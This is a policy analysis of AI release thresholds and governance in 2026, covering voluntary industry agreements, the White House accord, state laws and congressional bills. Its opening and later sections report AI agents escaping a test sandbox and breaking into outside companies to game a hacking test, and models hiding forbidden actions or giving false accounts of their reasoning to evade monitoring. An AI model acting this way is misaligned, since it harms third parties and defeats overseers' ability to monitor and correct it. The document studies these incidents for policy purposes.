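A developer also needs a threshold for internal use. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a check it had never required before. The system card reports that Anthropic's models had in rare cases done clearly forbidden things, and in even rarer cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

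OpenAI had a worse incident that summer. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a hacking test. One was Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate the attack, as described earlier. Axios reported that another was Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

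No policy on public release could have prevented this, because the model mainly responsible was still in internal testing. The companies that were broken into had not agreed to take part in the test. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a product, but they may not learn of a dangerous internal test until something goes wrong. A careless developer can therefore put others at risk without having a comparable product on the market.

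On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

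Readers can't check these accounts, and the article doesn't show what share of employees agree. The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few people are worried, and the companies did not dismiss the worry in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

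## 2023 to 2026: voluntary agreements on a common minimum

A developer that holds a model back alone loses customers, and a rival may soon release something comparable, as OpenAI did 16 days after the Mythos announcement. If every developer with a comparable system held back at the same time, none would lose customers to the others. Developers can try to arrange this by agreeing on a minimum standard that all their releases must meet.

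Each member usually promises to keep to the common minimum only as long as every other developer with a comparable system does. A careful company risks little by promising this, because the promise no longer binds it if the others refuse. Anthropic's safety policy already makes some of the company's delays depend on its rivals, but Anthropic set those conditions alone. In an agreement, the developers set the conditions together, so each knows what the others have promised.

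### Five members and one holdout

In the earlier example, developers A, B, C and D each had a system with a 3 percent chance of causing serious harm, and D released it because D tolerated a risk of up to 5 percent. Suppose a fifth developer, E, has the same system, and all five agree to release nothing with a risk above 0.5 percent. As long as D keeps to the agreement, nobody releases the system, although D would have accepted the risk.

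A sixth developer, F, is six months behind, also tolerates 5 percent, and refuses to sign. When F catches up, it releases its own version, the five promises lapse, and the effective threshold is 5 percent again. A partial agreement can delay this only by its members' lead over the nearest holdout, which here is about six months at most, and less if F steals a member's model or trains its own on a member's answers.

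An agreement's effect depends more on which developers sign than on how many do. If three holdouts are 6, 9 and 14 months behind, getting the closest one to sign extends the delay from six months to nine. If only the other two sign, the delay remains six months.

The delay also depends on what the members stop doing. If they stop releasing systems but keep developing them, they stay six months ahead of F and can delay each new capability by up to six months. If they also stop development, F catches up after six months. But an agreement that covers only releases would let members use dangerous systems internally, which can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Most of the proposals made in 2026 were about development.

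Six months can be useful because, by Commey's formula, defenders who need about five months on average to protect themselves would probably finish in time.

### What makes the promise credible

F's release is predictable, but one of the five members could also break the agreement. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so within six months, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent.

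Members first have to define what they are limiting, because a limit on one class of model can leave a company's total use of computing power almost unchanged. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had to move its Astra model to more secure computers after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had set out to contain one class of model and not to slow its research. But if several companies agreed to pause their most advanced models without limiting their total computing power, each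 could comply and carry on at nearly full speed.

Releases are easier to verify than development. Rivals can see that a developer has published a model, though they may not be able to tell whether it met the agreed safety standard. A hidden training run is much harder to detect. Outside evaluators could check both releases and development if the companies gave them enough access.

Breaking the agreement also has to carry a penalty. In the Toulouse example where the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, a firm earns 0.035 more by releasing alone than it would if both firms waited. An expected penalty above that amount would remove the reason to cheat. If the other firm could detect only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be above 0.07. The members could end the agreement when someone breaks it, but this also punishes those who complied, and it comes too late if the firm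 that broke it has already published a model's weights.

Competition law limits what the members may agree to. American and European law both forbid competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint decision to withhold a product closely resembles such an agreement, whatever the motive. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. Any common standard also risks becoming a maximum instead of a minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

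AI companies would therefore face less antitrust risk if they agreed on test methods, or on a minimum standard that any member could exceed, than if they agreed on release dates. They can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A law authorising the agreement would protect them most, but the agreement would then no longer be purely voluntary.

### The first commitments, 2023 and 2024

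*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 GovAI proposal, calls for leading developers to pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, the survey question did not mention rivals that continue development.

The agreements companies signed were weaker. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Among other things, the companies promised to test their systems before release, but they did not promise to withhold a system that did badly in those tests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice. The Forum has no power to stop a member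 from releasing a model.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to a common minimum. At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which later published GLM-5.3 and is one of the developers most likely to stay out of an American agreement.

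The commitments were weak because each company chose its own tolerance. Developer D could have signed, published a tolerance of 5 percent and released its system without violating them. Companies also faced no penalty for ignoring the commitments. They were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025, but several still had not by October 2025.

### Anthropic's call for a way to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", though they didn't ask anyone to stop.

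Their conditions, as Quartz reported them, closely resemble the conditional agreement in the example. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Clark and Favaro wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They did not specify what would trigger a pause or what would happen to a developer that cheated, and Anthropic promised only to organise discussions and publish the results.

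The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause invited suspicion. The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and it had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing that same week. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to how close together the filing and the call were. A leading company has something to gain from a pause that freezes everyone's position. But investors who value a company at nearly a trillion dollars expect it to grow quickly, and a pause would make that harder, so Anthropic's financial interest is less clear than the timing suggests. Doubts about its motives are a good reason for others to help write the terms of any pause, but they aren't a reason to oppose verification, which would apply to Anthropic too.

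The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) raises a more basic objection by disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If this objection is right, there is much less need to pause development. A minimum standard for releases could still be justified, since a model can help criminals break into computers without improving itself.

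### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of leading AI companies took up the idea on 28 July in a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved that day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. IFP, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names senior signatories including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

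The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one, with a third party to support it.

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. This support makes the statement more than a staff protest, but it is less of a challenge to the companies than the number of signatures suggests, because an employer can easily endorse a request that is addressed to somebody else and places no obligation on any company. The signatories Nolan names all work for American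 companies or their subsidiaries.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". But experts Nolan consulted said that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its newest deployment models for two weeks. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A leading company can evidently manage a short pause, but a year's pause would use up a lead of a few months and leave its competitors ahead. Companies can therefore reasonably cite the risk of falling behind as a reason against a long pause, but not against short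 ones.

The legislators behind frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California also thought the companies could do more without waiting for the federal government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all leading developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but did not see the framework as a substitute for government action. They left its thresholds and penalties to the companies.

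### Pachocki's safety bars

Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further than the statement he had signed in July. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, should develop into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until then, because he thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

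Part of Pachocki's reason was that OpenAI could rely less and less on one of its main ways of checking its models. The company reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and avoids training on that reasoning so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

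These limits would be enforced, though they concern development more than release and Pachocki does not suggest how high they should be. He also describes the pressure that makes them necessary, writing that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". If the chief scientist of a leading company sees no other way to stay in front, an appeal to restraint is unlikely to be enough.

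OpenAI adopted part of this as company policy on 9 September. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He also called for mandatory national rules, but wants them to apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He argues that most open models don't compete at the frontier and that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

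That would spare small companies a heavy burden. It could also exempt developer F, which is six months behind and may publish a system that nobody can recall. Lehane acknowledges that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. A rule whose threshold rises with the most capable systems would then stop covering abilities that were dangerous enough to restrict a few months earlier. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but it would cover more and more developers over time.

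New York Assemblymember Alex Bores questioned OpenAI's sincerity, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In his post, Lehane lists the Massachusetts audits among the measures OpenAI supports and admits that the company had declined to endorse some of the other bills it now backs.

### The planned standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. Industry would pay for most of it, because the tests need a great deal of computing power and expert staff. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits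 Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

Without oversight, the new body lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, a government commission approves its rules, and it can fine members or expel them from the business. An AI developer that disliked the new body's rules could choose not to join.

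Still, this is the plan most likely to produce a common bar for release. If the members agreed on tests and promised not to release a model that failed them, the least cautious of the three could no longer set the bar for the others. The companies have not published a pass mark or said what would happen to a member that ignored a bad result. Their plan also needs more members. Open models trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on cyberattack tasks in 2026, so without the Chinese developers the body could hold back a new hacking ability for roughly that long. The delay would be shorter if Meta or xAI had a comparable system and stayed out.

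Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. Gomez competes with these companies, but his concern is reasonable. Three rich companies could choose tests that smaller ones couldn't afford, or use a shared pause to protect their positions.

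The companies could answer much of this by publishing the tests, charging small developers less, admitting any developer that wants to join, and giving outsiders a majority on the board. They could also leave prices and launch dates out of the discussions. Government supervision would do more to keep the body honest and to protect it under competition law, so launching the body without that supervision makes Gomez's objection considerably stronger.

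### The White House accord

President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that companies training and deploying leading models should have:

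1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
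4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord created no new legal duties, but it left open the possibility of governments later writing its measures into law.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Companies that write their own rules will probably choose rules they find acceptable. But this may be why Meta and xAI signed at all, and neither is part of the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning.

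Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord, and no Chinese developer did either. Two months later, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model. On Raschka's general scale, Ergo was 175 days behind closed models, almost exactly the position of the holdout in the example. There is no sign that Ergo was too dangerous to publish, and the accord would not have prevented its release even if Amazon had signed.

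Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. When asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would act. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive the public and might one day have to decide whether breaking a safety promise counts as deception. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

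In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) defends the accord as a step towards self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. This view has some merit, because internal controls can fail in ways an auditor would notice. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A board committee that heard such concerns directly might have acted on them.

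The government followed up in October, when its new AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

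Dates make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises, and a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have to explain why. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also appears to set its own "minimum internal standards", so these could differ as widely as the thresholds companies published after Seoul.

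### Which of these sets a bar for release

| Initiative | Who takes part | Enforcement | Does it set a bar for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | None | Yes, but each company chooses its own |
| Anthropic's call, June 2026 | Anthropic | Developers would verify one another | No. It concerns a future option to pause development |
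| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees | None | No. It is a request for future tools |
| Pachocki's proposal, September 2026 | OpenAI's chief scientist | Auditors, agencies or international bodies | It would set one for development, at a level nobody has specified |
| Standards body, planned for early 2027 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | None announced | Possibly, through tests before release |
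| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | None | No. It covers controls, audits and board oversight |

If developer D signed the accord, it would have to monitor its system, hire an auditor and report to its board. The auditor might confirm that D's controls worked as intended and that the remaining risk was 3 percent. D could then release the system, because 3 percent is below the 5 percent it tolerates. An audit would make a difference if D had underestimated the risk or D's managers had hidden it from the board, but it would not change the decision of a developer that understood the risk and accepted it. The new safety requirements that OpenAI announced in November would not change that decision either, because they apply only to OpenAI.

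If banks, hospitals and governments refused to buy models that had not passed the planned standards body's tests, outside developers that sell to them would have some reason to join. A developer that gives its weights away would have less reason, and the people most likely to misuse a downloaded model won't check whether it passed.

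## 2024 to 2026: laws that set a minimum

A law can bind a developer that would never sign an agreement, as aviation law binds every aircraft manufacturer. An AI law that did the same to the least cautious developer would have to pass four tests:

1. It covers every developer with a comparable system, including those that publish weights.
2. It requires a level of safety, and not just a document in which the developer describes its own.
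3. It applies before release, because nobody can recall published weights.
4. Somebody enforces it, and breaking it costs more than obeying it.

A law that fails one of these can still do some good, but it leaves developer D a way to release its system. The Seoul commitments did the same by letting each company choose its own risk tolerance.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is equally capable, which matters because followers often match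 a leader's abilities with less computing power. Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act comes close to covering every comparable model offered in Europe.

The Act is weaker on the level of safety, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, define tiers of risk in advance, explain which tiers they consider acceptable, and promise to develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Developer D could argue for its 5 percent under the code, but it would have to justify the figure to a regulator with the power to disagree.

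The code requires the risk from a developer's own model to be acceptable, which leaves little room for the excuse that a rival has already released something just as dangerous. A developer may do a lighter assessment if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but it must know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards. It must also have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so A couldn't use a dangerous model released by D as its reference.

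A weakness of the code is that models on sale before it came out can serve as references without having gone through its assessment. Repeated comparisons still can't raise the accepted level of dangerous ability much, because a new model must score no higher than its reference on tests of that ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. Company policies that allow a small increase over the riskiest rival don't have this limit.

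A developer that has signed the code sends the Commission a safety report at about the time of release and doesn't wait for approval. The Commission can later order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. This power is useful for hosted models but comes too late for models whose weights are public.

The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring into compliance the models they released before August 2025.

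### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify what chance of such an incident would be too high.

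New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026) reported its enactment. Although "unreasonable" is vague, the ban would have given a court a standard for judging D's decision other than D's own policy.

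Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | In force | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
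| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Register, publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, with registration already open | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
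| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 | Civil penalties |

The revenue thresholds spare small companies, but they may also exempt a developer that gives away the weights of a highly capable model and so earns little. The penalties are small too. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's largest fine for one violation. If releasing early were worth $50 million to that company, complying would be more profitable only if it expected more than 50 such fines.

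Under SB 53, a developer cannot dismiss a risk just because a rival's chatbot already gives out the same information. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if they can get it from a library book or some other source that isn't a general-purpose AI model.

### When a law enforces a company's own rules

Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework risked only its reputation. Now California's attorney general can sue it under SB 53. The law binds a careful company to its framework, but the company writes that framework itself and can change it.

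A developer that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. D could therefore raise its tolerance from 1 to 5 percent on Monday, release its system on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later, although it would have to publish a report on the model by Tuesday. The law doesn't define a good justification, so D might be able to cite a competitor's launch.

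A company with a competitor clause doesn't even need to rewrite its framework, because using the clause is allowed under it. The law could help by enforcing the clause's conditions. For example, if OpenAI's legal framework included the conditions in its competitor clause, the state could penalise the company for skipping them. A looser promise, such as Anthropic's to "strongly consider" pausing, would be much harder for a court to enforce.

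When a law enforces a company's own safety document, the company has a reason to promise less or to keep its ambitious promises out of that document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is also separate from its older safety policy. Companies may do this for reasons other than evasion, since a legal text has to be precise and an internal policy changes often. But it means that their best-known promises may not be the enforceable ones.

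An early dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The dispute did not depend on whether the release was safe enough, because the law sets no standard for that.

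### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress would extend the state approach nationwide and add an emergency brake. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. They had released a much broader 269-page draft in June, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained in September.

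The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts AI developers into three tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, which over the past three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would also have to publish and follow a framework and hire a yearly auditor. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their protections are good enough and report at least every six months.

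A developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a tier. One that spent $5 billion and gave its models away would stay in the lowest tier, though it might set the effective threshold. The government could also raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computing needed for a given dangerous ability halved every year, a system that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and the law would not cover a newcomer that built it then at all.

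Unlike the state laws, the bill sets a safety standard. A model's protections are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. If D's system has a 3 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $3 billion, and D passes if the expected benefits are larger. A company with a billion users would meet this standard more easily than a small company with an equally dangerous model.

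But the bill doesn't require anyone to meet the standard. The outside organisation would use the standard to recommend corrections, and the company would have to answer in writing within 14 days. A company could be fined for failing to hire the organisation, give it access or respond to it, but not for having inadequate protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, giving his first impressions in *AI #179 Part 2*, also noted that nothing in the bill obliges a company to bring catastrophic risk below a set level. A published verdict that a company's protections are inadequate would still embarrass it, and might matter in court if someone were later harmed.

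The emergency power is much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Before making the full finding, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Since orders can cover internal use, they could apply to an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

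How often the government could use this power depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, argues that officials would learn a lot but could act only on large events. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model even if no one was hurt, but neither would automatically justify an order. The bill may be looser than the essay suggests, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, not an impending disaster. The Secretary could argue that a dangerous model already qualifies on the day before its release, and courts would have to decide whether it does.

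The order would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law when the government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, officials citing such a risk would have needed a finding by the Secretary, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it could rule out a quick response to a smaller danger.

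The bill treats rival models inconsistently. Like SB 53, it doesn't let a developer discount dangerous information because another AI model already provides it. But its definition of weapons risk covers only assistance that "is not publicly available". If D had published a model that helps people make a weapon, A could argue that this help was now public, so its own model presented no catastrophic risk of that kind. Congress could close this gap by adding the same exclusion for AI models to the definition of weapons risk.

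Enforcement would depend heavily on a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue for fines of up to $1 million a day, so Mowshowitz was too pessimistic in worrying that nobody could enforce the law if the Under Secretary were uninterested. However, the Under Secretary would write the rules for opting in, and only the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

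### The Senate's competing bills

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner said he would keep trying, but he didn't expect Congress back until after the November elections.

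Warner had introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's central rule would require developers to give a model's weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before releasing it. A company would be fined at least $100,000 for each day it kept a model available without complying, or at least $36.5 million a year. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the agency couldn't block the release or make the company fix problems the agency found. The bill identifies models by what they can do instead of by computing power, so it could cover an efficient follower that the FRONTIER Act would miss. D would have to hand over its model, wait three weeks and listen to advice, but it could then release the model regardless of that advice.

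A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to setting a condition on release. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme. The bill would count publishing an open-source system as deployment and set a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which is a strong answer to the problem of open weights. But developers would only have to take part in the testing, not pass it. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

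Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a bill that might have passed more of the tests. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the government block models it judged unsafe and letting companies challenge those decisions in court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should test the models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

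Two narrower proposals also bear on the lowest bar. Mowshowitz describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page House bill that would require larger companies to be able to shut a model down on request, though the requirement can't apply to published weights. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would protect developers from antitrust law if they coordinated a delay to reduce AI security risks and notified the attorney general first. That would remove one of the main legal obstacles to a voluntary agreement, but a holdout could still ignore the agreement.

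### Anthropic's proposals of June and October

On testing, Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay goes further than the bills. It proposes compulsory independent tests of every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

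On paper, this passes the tests on level, timing and enforcement, because someone other than the developer would decide before release what was acceptable and could act on that decision. Coverage would depend on the computing threshold. The essay doesn't specify what level of risk would be unacceptable, which is the hardest part to write.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more limited. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the testers would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both rely on an imminent danger, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release first and defend the decision afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to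 win in court first. Anthropic might reply that a judge is a good protection against a vindictive administration, and the company has reason to want that protection. But if a developer can publish weights in minutes, a government that must first win in court will often act too late.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

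| Proposal | What happens before release? | Who can stop a release, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer publishes its own risk assessment | The Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warner's July bill | The National Security Agency gets the weights 21 days ahead | Nobody, once the developer has complied |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | The developer joins a federal testing programme | The law forbids release by a developer that doesn't take part |
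| Senate leaders' draft | Undecided | The government, if it judges the model unsafe |
| Amodei's June proposal | An outsider tests the model in four areas | The government, if the risk is unacceptable |
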